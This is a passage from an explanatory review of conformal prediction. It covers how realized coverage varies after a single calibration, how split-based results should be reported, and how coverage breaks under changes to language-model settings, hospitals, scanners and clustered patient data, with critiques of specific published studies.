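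For published methods, the average can also distinguish a sound calibration rule from an unsound one. Badshah and colleagues compared SCOPE with a rule that matches the 10% error rate on the calibration half without correcting for the finite sample. The uncorrected rule's average error was between 10.1% and 12.4%.

### One calibration can fall well below the average

A user who deploys a system gets one threshold, and wants to know its realized coverage. The average over splits hides how much this varies, but the theory describes the variation exactly. Marques (2023), in *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction*, proves that with exchangeable data and no tied scores, realized coverage follows the distribution

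Beta(k, n + 1 − k), where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉.

The distribution of coverage depends only on the calibration size and the target. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that if there are tied scores, this distribution is a lower bound on coverage.

The formula comes from replacing each calibration score with the share of all future cases that score no higher. These shares behave like n random numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The threshold is the k-th smallest calibration score, so its realized coverage is the k-th smallest of these numbers, which follows the Beta distribution.

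With ten calibration cases and a 90% target, k is ⌈9.9⌉ = 10. The threshold is the largest score, so realized coverage is the largest of ten random numbers. It falls below 85% only if all ten numbers do, and the chance of that is

0.85¹⁰ ≈ 0.197.

About one calibration in five therefore gives a system with less than 85% coverage. With 50 cases, k is 46, and coverage falls below 85% if at least 46 of the 50 numbers do. The binomial formula puts the chance of that at about 11%. The same calculation gives the other entries for a 90% target:

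| Calibration cases | Average coverage | Chance that realized coverage is below 90% | Chance that it is below 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.9% | 35% | 20% |
| 50 | 90.2% | 43% | 11% |
| 200 | 90.0% | 47% | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 90.0% | 48% | under 0.001% |

Average coverage barely changes from row to row, while the risk of a serious shortfall almost disappears. The chance that coverage falls even slightly below 90% rises towards a half, because the distribution of coverage narrows around the target with more data. It is therefore normal for a calibrated system to cover a little less than its target, and this doesn't contradict the theorem.

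### Does it matter that hospitals calibrate only once?

Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues argue that this variation undermines a common selling point of conformal prediction, that its guarantee holds for calibration sets of any size (*A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, 2025; journal version in *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, 2026).

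Researchers tested this with a model that sorts images of colon tissue into nine types, two of them associated with cancer. They trained the model on 10,000 images and divided the rest into two parts. They split one part into many small calibration sets and used the other to measure the coverage that each set produced. At a 90% target, average coverage was above 90%, as the theorem requires. But 19% of the calibration sets of ten images gave coverage below 85%, close to the 20% that the Beta distribution predicts.

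Kladny and colleagues say that the standard theorem assumes frequent recalibration on fresh data, but a hospital calibrates once and uses the same threshold for many patients. They warn that a hospital that relies on the theorem with a small calibration set may get a false sense of safety.

The practical warning is right, but the description of the theorem is slightly inaccurate, because the theorem doesn't require anyone to recalibrate. If a thousand hospitals each calibrate once, on ten of their own cases, their coverage will average about 91%, as the theorem guarantees. But about 200 of them will have coverage below 85% for as long as they keep the same threshold, and their patients don't benefit from the average.

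Kladny and colleagues also overstate their case when they write that the standard guarantee "has no implications" for coverage after a single calibration. If the error rate averages at most 10%, then at most half of all calibrations can have an error rate of 20% or more, because otherwise the average would exceed 10%. This limit is weak, but the Beta distribution gives a much tighter one that requires only exchangeability and distinct scores. A hospital can therefore calculate its risk of a coverage shortfall before labeling any cases.

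The number of calibration cases a hospital needs depends on how large a shortfall in coverage it can accept. Marques calculates that, for a 90% target, 128 cases keep realized coverage within five points of the target with 95% probability, while keeping it within one point takes 3,448. Kladny and colleagues say that guarantees for a single calibration become useful only with very large calibration sets, which is fair for a tolerance of one point but too pessimistic for five. Even 128 labelled cases may be hard to find for a rare disease, and a hospital that sets a separate threshold for each patient group needs that many in every group.

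The variation isn't a special weakness of conformal prediction, either. Duchi (2025), in *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction*, shows that the typical gap between realized coverage and the target shrinks in proportion to

√(α(1 − α)/n),

so halving it takes four times as many cases. Duchi points out that this is also about as precisely as anyone could measure the coverage of a fixed system from n cases. Ten patients are too few to establish an error rate by any method. What is peculiar to conformal prediction is that a true theorem, quoted without the calibration size, can make ten look like enough. Kladny and colleagues exempt methods that bound realized coverage directly, such as the one that Quach and colleagues use.

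The same variation appears with language models. In *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026), models either answer a reasoning problem or abstain, and calibration is meant to limit the share of wrong answers. With a 6.5% target and 500 calibration problems, that share averaged 6.4% over 2,000 random splits of one dataset, with a standard deviation of 1.2 percentage points. With 50 calibration problems, the standard deviation was 2.6 points.

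That study first used a single fixed split and failed its own pass criteria on it. A later analysis re-split the data 5,000 times and found that wrong answers exceeded both main targets in 37% of splits. In 13% of splits, both error rates were at least as high as in the original one. The original failure was therefore at least partly due to fairly ordinary bad luck. The paper still counts it as a failure, rightly, because otherwise researchers could explain away any disappointing split by reshuffling.

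### A result just below the target may be noise

Readers can also make the opposite mistake and treat a small shortfall as a broken guarantee. In *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs*, Mehmood, Alharbi and colleagues (2026) built a system that identifies the type of white blood cell in a microscope image. For an external test, they took 2,000 images from a different dataset, calibrated on 1,000 and tested on the other 1,000. Coverage was 94.6% at a 95% target, 90.2% at 90% and 80.4% at 80%. In their table, "Target met?" is marked "No" for the 95% target and "Yes" for the other two, and they write that those two "meet their theoretical guarantee".

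Is 94.6% a surprisingly low result? Two kinds of chance affect it: which images went into the calibration half, and which went into the test half. For n calibration cases and m test cases, the variance of measured coverage is

p(1 − p)(n + m + 1) / (m(n + 2)), where p = k/(n + 1).

Here n and m are both 1,000, k is 951 and p is 0.950. The standard deviation is 0.97 percentage points, so the observed coverage of 94.6% is less than half a standard deviation below the expected value. With a random split and correct code, coverage would be 94.6% or lower in about 34% of such tests and below 95% in about 46%, so the shortfall is ordinary sampling noise. A result below 93% would be reason to look for a fault, since chance alone would produce it only about one time in forty.

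By the same reasoning, the two results marked "Yes" don't confirm the guarantee. The theorem bounds expected coverage, and the coverage in a single test can fall above or below it. Under their table, Mehmood and colleagues correctly state the bound in terms of expected coverage, but in the next sentence they leave out the word "expected" and write that 1,000 calibration images guarantee at least 95.0%. Elsewhere they are more careful, noting that a value below target doesn't show the method is invalid, but does mean they can't claim their evaluation met the target.

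They also report 94.2% coverage at the 95% target on 3,205 images from their original dataset. These images come from only 16 test patients, and the calibration images come from about six others. If every image were a separate random draw, the standard deviation would be about 0.7 points, and this shortfall would be unremarkable too. Images from one patient tend to resemble each other, so the uncertainty is probably larger than that, but the formula can't be used to calculate how much larger.

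In an additional check, Mehmood and colleagues applied the threshold from their original dataset to all 2,000 external images without recalibrating, and coverage at the 95% target was 94.1%. This figure is more useful to another laboratory than the recalibrated 94.6%. No theorem guaranteed it and it didn't come from shuffling the data into random splits, so it could have been much lower. However, it comes from one transfer between two datasets, and the team first removed three cell types that the second dataset doesn't contain.

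### What to report

A paper that uses random splits should give the number of calibration cases, the number of test cases and the spread of the results, preferably as a histogram. It should also give the share of splits that fall below the target, and the share below some lower level that would matter in practice. Badshah and colleagues do part of this by shading one standard deviation around their average error rates, which shows that results for the weakest judge varied most from split to split.

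For example, a paper might report: "With 1,000 calibration and 1,000 test questions and a 90% target, coverage averaged 90.0% over 1,000 random splits of one dataset. Coverage was between about 87% and 93% in 95% of splits, and below 90% in 47%." The last figure may alarm readers who expect the guarantee to hold in every split, so the paper should add that coverage falls below 90% in about this share of splits even when the code is correct.

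When scores are distinct, even this histogram of plain coverage can be calculated from the target and the sizes of the calibration and test sets, because it depends only on how the shuffle mixes the ranks of the scores. It is therefore no better evidence about future patients than the average is, but it does show readers how far coverage can stray from the target after a single calibration. When scores are tied, or when a method controls something other than coverage, this calculation no longer works and the researcher has to measure the spread.

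Many papers instead attach a standard error to the average, which can badly mislead readers. In the example above, test coverage has a standard deviation of about 1.3 points between splits. With 1,000 splits, the standard error is 0.04 points, and the paper could report "90.0% ± 0.04". This standard error measures only how precisely the researchers computed the average over splits. They could halve it by running four times as many splits, without labelling any new questions. The realized coverage of a deployed system with 1,000 calibration cases has a standard deviation of about 0.95 points, more than twenty times the standard error, but a reader might take "± 0.04" to mean that the system will have almost exactly 90% coverage.

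Overlap between splits makes the problem worse for set sizes and for the share of questions answered. Badshah and colleagues call their 1,000 splits independent. The shuffles are independent, but they all reuse the same 2,000 comparisons, so any two calibration halves share about half of their comparisons. If the original sample contained too many easy comparisons, the measured share of questions answered would be too high across all 1,000 splits, and a standard error across splits wouldn't reveal it. *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels* (2026) handles this well by stating that its 95% intervals over ten random splits measure "random split variation, not uncertainty over future datasets or changing judge models".

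Some methods, like Dong and Shinnou's, limit a finished system's error rate to α with probability at least 1 − δ. For these, the most relevant figure is how often the error rate exceeds α. Uddin, Khider and Bauer (2026) report this figure in *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*. Their method decides which inputs a simple decision tree can handle in place of a larger model. It is meant to ensure, with 90% probability, that the tree does unacceptably worse than the larger model on at most a share α of the inputs the tree receives. They tested it on 35 datasets with six definitions of "unacceptably worse", for a total of 210 attempts at each α.

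At α = 20%, the average failure rate was between 12% and 15% for the three most lenient definitions, below the limit. But the failure rate exceeded the limit in 8 (12%) of the 66 attempts in which the method sent any inputs to the tree. At α = 10%, it did so in 7 of 34 (21%). Uddin and colleagues compare these violation rates with the promised 10% and attribute the 21% to small samples and borderline cases.

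The comparison needs care because the guarantee covers all 210 attempts and counts an attempt as a success if the tree receives nothing. Counted that way, the 21% becomes 7 in 210, or about 3%. But the proof has the same gap as Dong and Shinnou's. Uddin and colleagues also appeal to fixed-sequence testing, yet their algorithm continues past failures until a threshold passes at the full level δ. Readers who saw only averages would have had no reason to look into this.

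A paper also has to define what it counts as a violation. *RouteNLP* (2026), which describes a system that sends requests to language models of different sizes, reports "coverage violation rates" that fall from 7.2% with 100 calibration examples to 3.9% with 1,000. The widths of the intervals it reports suggest that these rates count individual examples that failed, whereas Uddin and colleagues count whole systems that exceeded their limit. A 7% rate of failed examples may be a modest overshoot of a 5% target, but the share of systems that failed does not measure how badly they failed.

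## Check whether a benchmark result carries over to a deployed language model

In a random-split experiment, the calibration and test questions go through the same model, prompt and settings. A deployed system seldom stays the same for long. An engineer may compress the model to save memory, the provider may release a new version, or someone may rewrite the prompt. Even if users ask the same questions as before, the changed system gives the answers different scores. The new scores may then not be exchangeable with the old ones, as the rank argument requires.

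### What has to stay fixed

Calibration leaves behind a single number, the threshold, which is meaningful only for the system that produced the calibration scores. In a product built on a language model, that system has up to six parts:

| Part | A typical change | Why the scores move |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | New instructions or new worked examples | The model spreads its probability over the options differently |
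| Model version | An update, further training or a new provider | The model gives other answers, with other levels of confidence |
| Decoding settings | A new temperature, or weights stored with fewer bits | Probabilities become more or less even, and sampled answers vary more or less |
| Retrieval source | A new document collection or search tool | The answer changes, and so does the evidence for scoring its claims |
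| Claim splitter | A different model or instruction | The same answer becomes fewer, longer claims or more, shorter ones |
| Scorer | A new model that rates the claims | The same claim gets a different number |

Temperature is the easiest of these to work through by hand. A language model divides its raw outputs by this number before turning them into probabilities, so a low temperature concentrates probability on the likeliest answers and a high one spreads it more evenly. When each answer is a single letter, halving the temperature squares every probability and rescales the results to add up to 1.

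In the earlier worked example, the threshold was 0.71 and the model gave options A to D the probabilities 0.52, 0.31, 0.12 and 0.05, so the set contained A and B. At half the temperature, the probabilities become about 0.705, 0.251, 0.038 and 0.007. The score of B rises from 0.69 to 0.75, which is above the threshold, so the set shrinks to A alone. If B is correct, the set no longer contains the correct answer. The model is as accurate as before because the ranking of the options hasn't changed, so a team that monitors only accuracy won't notice the problem.

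A benchmark result may also fail to carry over when the model or prompt changes. *Continual Calibration* (2026) reports that when developers repeatedly fine-tune a language model, coverage can collapse before accuracy does. It also notes that existing conformal methods for language models assume the model stays fixed. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), Salem, Pontes and colleagues found that a threshold calibrated with one prompt template did not carry over to another. Recalibrating on examples in the new template fixed the problem.

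The mix of users' questions matters as much as the template. Salem and colleagues let models decline questions and calibrated them to keep the error rate among answered questions at or below 10%, with at most a 5% chance of exceeding it. They calibrated on equal shares of easy, medium and hard science questions, then tested on a mix in which half were hard. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, exceeded the 10% limit in 47% of trials, compared with 11% without the shift. Its average error rate after the shift was 9.9%, so a typical overshoot was small. The team had defined "hard" by the model's own score, which makes failure more likely. When they used another model's score instead, Qwen3-4B exceeded the limit in 31% of trials, still far above the allowed 5%.

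### The same questions under different settings

Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, measured how much coverage depends on settings alone. They ran eight small open models, with 1.5 to about 7 billion parameters, in twelve configurations each. The configurations combined four temperatures, from 0.5 to 2, with three levels of quantization (storing a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory). For each model, the training, prompt template and questions stayed the same.

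In the main experiment, the deployed configuration was always 4-bit weights and a temperature of 0.5. Doula and Mühlhäuser calibrated each model once in that configuration and once in each of the other eleven, always with a 90% target. The table shows the resulting coverage, averaged over the eight models. Its last column uses whichever calibration configuration gave each model the lowest coverage.

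| Benchmark | Matched settings | Mismatched, average | Mismatched, worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions, up to ten options) | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% |
| DBpedia-14 (sorting texts into 14 topics) | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% |
| MobileActions (choosing a phone function) | 90.1% | 89.7% | 88.2% |

On MMLU-Pro, coverage fell far below the target for all eight models, and the lowest coverage was 44.3%. On MobileActions, a mismatch made little difference on average. Models also differed on the same benchmark. On DBpedia-14, average mismatched coverage was 79.5% for one model and 94.6%, above the target, for another.

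Doula and Mühlhäuser offer no theory that predicts the direction of the error, but the way the threshold is calculated explains much of the effect of temperature. If a model is often wrong, the 90% threshold falls among questions whose correct option had a low probability. Calibrating at a higher temperature raises those probabilities, which lowers the scores and makes the threshold too strict for a system running at 0.5. If a model is right more than 90% of the time, the threshold falls among questions it got right. A higher temperature raises the scores for those questions, so the threshold becomes too lenient. Qwen2.5-7B, which had 94.6% coverage on DBpedia-14, is an example of the second case.

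An accurate model should therefore lose coverage in the opposite case, when a team calibrates at a low temperature and deploys at a high one. This may be why Doula and Mühlhäuser found that one model's worst-case coverage on DBpedia-14, averaged over all four deployment temperatures, was only 22%.

The 63.9% figure shouldn't be used as a rule of thumb, because it comes from the temperature at which mismatches did the most damage. The average over the four deployment temperatures is 84.2%. Even with matched settings, the MMLU-Pro sets held about seven options on average, so they were of little use. Frontier models are far more accurate than the eight tested, and the size of the effect for them is unknown.

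The evidence is much stronger for temperature than for quantization. Doula and Mühlhäuser conclude that a mismatch in either is enough to cause the problem, but nine of the eleven mismatched configurations in each comparison have a different temperature, so their averages don't isolate the effect of quantization. A team that knows both temperatures could avoid most of the damage by rescaling the probabilities before scoring. This doesn't work for a system that samples free-text answers, because the temperature changes the answers themselves.

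### Claim filtering when the model or its errors change

Claim filtering involves all six parts. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* tested it on retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model receives reference documents along with the question. In the first experiment, Qwen3-4B wrote the test answers, and the researchers compared two calibration sets of 50 examples each. One was Mohri and Hashimoto's hand-labelled set of GPT-4 answers. The other contained Qwen3-4B's answers to questions from the same pool as the test questions.

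With the GPT-4 examples, the share of answers free of false claims could fall below the target, especially when the target was high. The drop was largest on competition mathematics. Some scorers that check whether a document supports a claim stayed at the target, but they deleted many more true claims. Their robustness was also unreliable, because they behaved differently when Llama-3.2-3B or SmolLM2-360M replaced Qwen.

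A team that borrows a published, hand-labelled dataset to save work would make this mistake. But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of changing the model. People labelled the GPT-4 examples, while GPT-5-nano labelled factuality in the new study, so some of the gap may come from a difference in how strictly they labelled. A threshold based on fifty examples is also noisy, so the drop on mathematics is better evidence than any small shortfall elsewhere.

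In the second experiment, GPT-5-nano rewrote 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in the test answers as plausible false ones. It kept a rewrite only if it judged that it might have produced the claim itself. On short biographies scored by Qwen3-4B, factuality fell sharply below target as the share of false claims grew. It rose again only at very high targets, where the filter also deleted most of the true claims.

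A filter can catch most false claims and still fail this test, because an answer fails if even one false claim remains. Suppose an answer contains five planted false claims and the filter has a 90% chance of removing each one. If the removals are independent, the filter removes all five with probability 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

The researchers then put false claims into the calibration answers too, while keeping the share in the test answers at 25%. With 10% in calibration, factuality was still far below target. It recovered with 25% or more, but many more answers ended up empty, and empty answers count as successes under the theorem. This repair also requires the operator to know roughly how many convincing errors the deployed model will make, which the experiment does not estimate. The test is deliberately harsh, and real errors may be easier to spot than ones selected for plausibility.

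Both experiments also assume perfect retrieval, where the documents always contain the answer or enough information to work it out. For the mathematics problems, GPT-5-nano wrote the reference material. A live search tool sometimes misses the right document, so even the matched results come from a system with better retrieval than most users will have.

### Recalibrate, or prepare for the worst setting

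The team can calibrate again after every change. Doula and Mühlhäuser's matched results show that this works, with coverage close to 90% on all four benchmarks. It takes little work for multiple-choice questions, because the answer key doesn't depend on the model and the team can run the same questions again. For free text, someone has to label the new system's answers. Recalibrating replaces the assumption that nothing changes with the assumption that the team learns of every change and has enough labelled cases each time. That may be hard to ensure when an outside company hosts the model.

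Salem and colleagues' kind of guarantee requires at least 29 answered calibration questions to certify an error rate of at most 10% with 95% confidence, even if the system makes no errors. With only 28, a system with a 10% error rate would still have a slightly more than 5% chance of answering them all correctly (0.9²⁸ ≈ 0.052). When they moved Llama-3.1-8B from MMLU-Pro to a school science benchmark and calibrated only on new examples, it could not answer any questions with 25 labels, but it answered 28% with 50 labels and 70% with 500.

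A service that switches among several configurations could pool the calibration scores from all of them. The coverage guarantee then holds on average across the configurations, if live traffic uses them in the same proportions. Coverage for an individual configuration can be much lower. In Doula and Mühlhäuser's main experiment, the pooled threshold covered only 68.6% of MMLU-Pro questions.

If nobody knows which configuration will be running, the team can calibrate each possible one separately and use the largest threshold. This gives at least 90% coverage in every configuration on the list, because raising a threshold can only add options to a set. The guarantee doesn't extend to an unlisted temperature or a new model version. In the main experiment, this method covered 92% of MMLU-Pro questions on average, with 7.5 options per set compared with 7.1 for matched calibration. The sets were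 only slightly larger because most of the models needed nearly the largest threshold. In a configuration that needs a lower threshold, the method returns more options than necessary.

Doula and Mühlhäuser also tried to infer the configuration from the probabilities it produces. That method splits the 10% error allowance between identifying the configuration and covering the answer, so its sets were even larger. For two of the Qwen models, coverage reached 100% because the sets contained nearly every option.

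### Reweight the calibration questions

Reweighting adjusts for a change in the mix of questions. If half the calibration questions were hard but 80% of live questions are, each hard calibration score counts 1.6 times and each easy one 0.4 times. Coverage is then valid if the weights are right and each kind of question still produces the same distribution of scores.

The second condition rules out any change to the model, the prompt template or the temperature. If users ask the same questions as before, all the weights equal 1 and reweighting returns the old threshold.

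Nobody knows the right weights for real prompts, so Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) estimate them from unlabelled prompts in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*. They turn each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, train a classifier to tell calibration prompts from new ones, and give more weight to calibration prompts that look new. They tested this on 16 open models by calibrating on one exam subject and testing on another, for all 272 ordered pairs of 17 subjects. With ordinary calibration, several models fell short of the 90% target on more than half of the pairs. Reweighting raised the median coverage of every model but made the prediction sets moderately larger.

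Lin and colleagues write that their theory shows the method "achieves valid coverage even when calibration and test distributions differ". What they prove is

coverage ≥ 1 − α − gap,

where the gap grows with the difference between the score distributions of the old and new questions. It is small if prompts with similar meanings produce similar score distributions, and this is the assumption that replaces exchangeability. It is plausible for neighbouring subjects, but nobody can check it without labelled answers from the new subject, which the method is meant to do without. The experiments support the method as an improvement. The theorem doesn't guarantee 90%.

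*CS-WCP* (Shihab and Afrin, 2026) is more explicit about what remains unknown. It builds prediction sets for LLM judges, with labels of correct or incorrect. The method divides the traffic into groups and allows for uncertainty about each group's size. Its bound subtracts one penalty for changes within the groups and another for changes in how often similar inputs are correct, and the paper states that unlabelled data can't put an upper limit on either.

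They also prove that without new labels, no method can guarantee coverage with small sets under the second kind of change. If the new data could make either label correct for any input, a method that guarantees 90% coverage must include each label at least 90% of the time, so its sets contain at least 1.8 of the two labels on average.

In 336 transfers between tasks, Shihab and Afrin's method raised average coverage from 88.2% to 96.2%, but its sets contained an average of 1.87 of the two possible labels, "correct" and "incorrect". A rule that ignored the data and returned both labels 96.2% of the time, and nothing otherwise, would average 1.92 labels. Most of the method's sets therefore contained both labels and gave little information about which one applied.

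### Decline the unusual questions

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SConU*, leave the threshold alone and refuse questions that look unlike the calibration set. They measure how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible answers, which indicates how unsure it is. For a new question, they compute

p = (1 + number of calibration questions at least as uncertain) / (n + 1)

and decline to answer if p is too low. With 99 calibration questions, of which four are at least as uncertain as the new one, p is 5/100.

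In the most striking test, Llama-3.1-8B answered mathematics questions with a threshold set on psychology questions and a tolerated error rate of 28%. The prediction sets missed the correct answer 83% of the time. On the questions that remained after screening, they missed it 15% of the time. This improvement is hard to judge without knowing how many mathematics questions the system declined, since declining all but the easiest would produce the same result. Results for a stricter screen suggest that this is a real concern. With thresholds from psychology or biology, the remaining sets averaged one option and in most subjects never missed the correct answer.

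The new assumption is that a question with ordinary uncertainty also has ordinary scores. This assumption fails when a model is confidently wrong about mathematics, and the screen doesn't catch the failure. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that one measure of uncertainty can't fully represent exchangeability, and suggest combining several.

Screening also changes what the original theorem guarantees, even when the data haven't shifted. Wang and colleagues set the cut-off for p equal to the tolerated error rate, so at 28% the system may decline up to 28% of ordinary questions. By the subgroup inequality, the error rate among the remaining 72% could be as high as 0.28/0.72, or 39%. It will probably be lower, because the screen removes the questions on which the model is least sure, but the theorem alone doesn't guarantee that it stays within 28%.

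They also use the screen within single subjects and treat small excesses over the tolerated rate as signs of outliers. On health questions, for example, one model missed an average of 10.2% of answers over 100 random splits, against a limit of 10%. An excess of 0.2 points is ordinary noise with random splits.

A better score can help even without screening. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* found that no scorer withstood every change, but *Beyond Surface Statistics* reports progress with a score that uses the model's internal layers as well as its answers. Across transfers between exam subjects, its average error was 11.9%, compared with 14.4% for the stricter version of SConU, and its sets were smaller. The researchers call this an empirical gain and say it doesn't restore formal validity when the subject changes.

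### Questions for a paper that never mentions deployment

Such a paper can have a sound theorem and correct code, but its coverage figure describes one frozen system and one pool of questions. Before relying on it elsewhere, a reader should ask:

- Which prompt, model version, temperature, numerical precision, documents, claim splitter and scorer produced the calibration scores?
- Which of these can someone other than the operator change, and how would the operator find out?
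- Is the deployed configuration known and fixed, drawn from a stable mixture, or unknown? Doula and Mühlhäuser want every evaluation to state this, because each case calls for a different calibration method.
- What coverage did the old threshold give after a realistic change, for each model and benchmark separately?
- If the method corrects for a shift, which part of the remaining gap can nobody measure without new labels?
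- How many extra options, declined questions or deleted claims did the correction cost?
- How many labelled examples does a recalibration need, and who will supply them after the next model update?

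## Check whether the calibration data match the patients seen later

The coverage guarantee requires later patients to be exchangeable with the calibration patients. In medicine, the two groups often come from different hospitals, scanners or years. A hospital can lose the guarantee when its patients or equipment change, even if the diagnostic model and its threshold stay the same.

*Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* (2026) uses a system that warns of deterioration in heart patients to illustrate three kinds of mismatch. A specialist heart centre may admit sicker patients than the general hospital that supplied the training data, which changes the inputs (covariate shift). The share of patients who deteriorate may also differ (label shift). If staff at the centre intervene earlier, patients with the same readings will deteriorate less often (concept drift).

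A new scanner or stain changes the image of the same patient. For brain scans, *Uncertainty Quantification Is Indispensable for Reliable Connectome-Based Graph Learning* (2026) lists magnet strength, manufacturers' scanning settings and demographic differences among the reasons exchangeability fails across imaging centres.

A change in prevalence is easy to overlook because each patient can look just like the earlier ones. Suppose one threshold covers 97% of healthy patients and 77% of patients with a disease. If 10% of patients have the disease, coverage is

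0.9 × 97% + 0.1 × 77% = 95%.

At a referral hospital where half the patients have it, the same threshold covers only 87%.

Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, produced both kinds of failure with tissue slides from five clinics. They trained and calibrated on three clinics, and coverage was on target for new images from those three but below target at the other two. Coverage also fell below target when they resampled the original test images to change the share that showed a tumour. A separate threshold for each diagnosis protects against a change in prevalence if the distribution of scores within each diagnosis stays the same.

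### Another scanner, laboratory or hospital

*Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction* (Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues, 2022) tested a model that detects and grades prostate cancer in biopsies. Its methods section describes conformal prediction as making predictions "at exact levels of confidence". With a tolerated error rate of 0.1%, the prediction sets missed the correct label once in 794 biopsies from the same laboratory and scanners as the training data. Without conformal prediction, the same model made 14 errors. The system referred 22% of the biopsies to a pathologist.

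That is a good result, but the theorem can't guarantee at least 99.9% here, let alone exactly 99.9%. The calibration set held 837 biopsies, and the rank formula gives a finite threshold at that target only with 999 or more. Applied strictly, the method would have returned both "benign" and "cancer" for every biopsy.

In one test on outside data, Olsson and colleagues used 449 slides that they had digitised on two different scanners, so only the scanner changed. A system built on images from one scanner kept its error rate within the tolerated level on that scanner's images, but exceeded that level at every setting on images from the other scanner. Calibration also failed on slides from a different Stockholm laboratory and from a hospital in Stavanger, Norway.

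They explain that exchangeability is often reasonable for patients from one hospital's area but less likely to hold across different healthcare settings. They also list the lack of prospective validation as a limitation, although they describe the Stavanger slides as "prospective validation" in a figure caption. A prospective study would fix the system first and then follow new patients as they arrived, but the outside slides came from a retrospective collection.

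A sepsis study shows how much error rates can change between hospitals. *Enhancing Patient Selection in Sepsis Clinical Trials Design* (Yang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that predicts whether a patient will die quickly, recover or remain ill. The researchers built it on data from 9,135 patients at one Boston hospital and tested it on 3,743 patients from a database covering many US hospitals. Each outcome had its own threshold. The table gives the share of patients whose prediction set named only wrong outcomes.

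| Tolerated error | Boston patients | Outside patients | Outside patients who recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.1% | 10.3% | 13.6% |
| 15% | 13.9% | 17.9% | 22.0% |
| 20% | 18.8% | 27.1% | 32.4% |
| 25% | 23.0% | 34.3% | 39.0% |

The top row looks reassuring, but 74% of the outside patients in that row got a set with more than one outcome.

Rapid death was twice as common in the outside group (8% against 4%). But recovery had its own threshold, so prevalence alone can't explain the last column. The scores of recovering patients must have changed too. The outside patients had more severe organ failure on average, and the two databases defined the start of sepsis differently. In Boston, the start depended on when doctors suspected infection and when organs began to fail. The other database lacked those times, so Yang and colleagues used the admission diagnosis and the time of intensive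 care admission.

They describe conformal prediction as "mathematically guaranteed to make reliable predictions" at a chosen error rate "for unknown samples that differ from the training data". This is roughly right if "differ" only means that the patients are new, but the study's own results contradict it if "differ" means that they come from a different population.

### A cancer classifier that kept its accuracy but lost coverage

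Yasar, Yagin and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification*, sorted pancreatic tumours into two subtypes by gene activity. They trained a model on 140 tumours from one research programme and tested it on 150 from another. Given one randomly chosen tumour of each subtype, the model ranked the two correctly about 96% of the time in the original group and 94% in the new one.

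Coverage was much worse on the new tumours. At a 95% target, the ordinary split method and a version weighted to correct for the shift each covered 84.7%, while two other conformal methods covered 85.3% and 78.0%. The abstract says that all four "plateaued near 0.85", which overstates the last method's coverage.

Part of this gap comes from the small calibration set rather than the move between groups. The set held 21 tumours, nine of them from the rarer subtype, and the split method used a separate threshold for each subtype. A 95% target needs at least 19 calibration cases per threshold. With nine cases, setting the threshold at the largest score covers 90% of new cases on average. Ties aside, expected coverage across both subtypes was therefore at most about 91%, even without any shift.

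Yasar and colleagues checked this by enlarging the calibration set to 70 tumours. Coverage rose to 93% at the 95% target but was only 82% at the 90% target. They conclude that the shift was the main cause. With samples this small, coverage varies by chance with a standard deviation of about four points. A shift is therefore likely, but it's unclear how much of the original ten-point gap it explains.

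### Many images from one patient

Calibration data can also mislead even when they come from the right hospital. A blood slide holds many cells, and a biopsy yields many small images. Cells on one slide share a patient, a stain and a microscope, so a model's predictions for them tend to be right or wrong together.

Suppose a laboratory calibrates on ten slides with 100 cells each. One slide in ten in the laboratory's wider supply is badly stained. The model misreads every cell on those slides and no cell on the others, so its true error rate is 10%. The chance that all ten calibration slides are well stained is

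0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%.

In that case, the laboratory sees 1,000 cells and no errors. If it treats the cells as independent, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is

1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.3%.

More than one laboratory in three would therefore certify an error rate of at most 0.3% for a system that is wrong 10% of the time. If the laboratory counts slides instead, it has ten observations without an error, and the upper limit is

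1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 26%.

This is much less impressive, but it's what ten slides can support.

Real slides are rarely all right or all wrong. If each slide has m cells and ρ is the correlation between cells on the same slide, n cells are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a modest correlation of 0.1, the laboratory's 1,000 cells are worth about 92.

*PathoSafe* (He, Hou and colleagues, 2026) measured the harm from such a mismatch on a public malaria dataset. Its system first cleans up poor images of blood cells and then decides whether each cell contains parasites. The goal was to certify, with 95% confidence, an upper limit on the error rate for such images. The calibration data contained 3,605 cells from only 30 slides.

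Treating the cells as independent gave an upper limit of 5.4%. He and colleagues then divided the data again 200 times, keeping all the cells from each slide on the same side. The limit held in only 40 of the 200 re-splits, or 20%, when it should have held in about 95%. Treating each slide as one observation gave a limit of 25.2%, which held in all 200. The re-splits reuse the same small pool of slides, so these results don't precisely estimate how often either limit would hold in new laboratories.

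Counting slides instead of cells also changed the study's conclusion. Without the clean-up step, the error rate on poor images was 23.9%. Under the limit based on cells, the step appeared to bring a large, certified improvement. The limit based on slides averaged 26.6% over three runs, which is above 23.9%, so no improvement could be certified. According to the study, certifying one would take about 38 independent slides.

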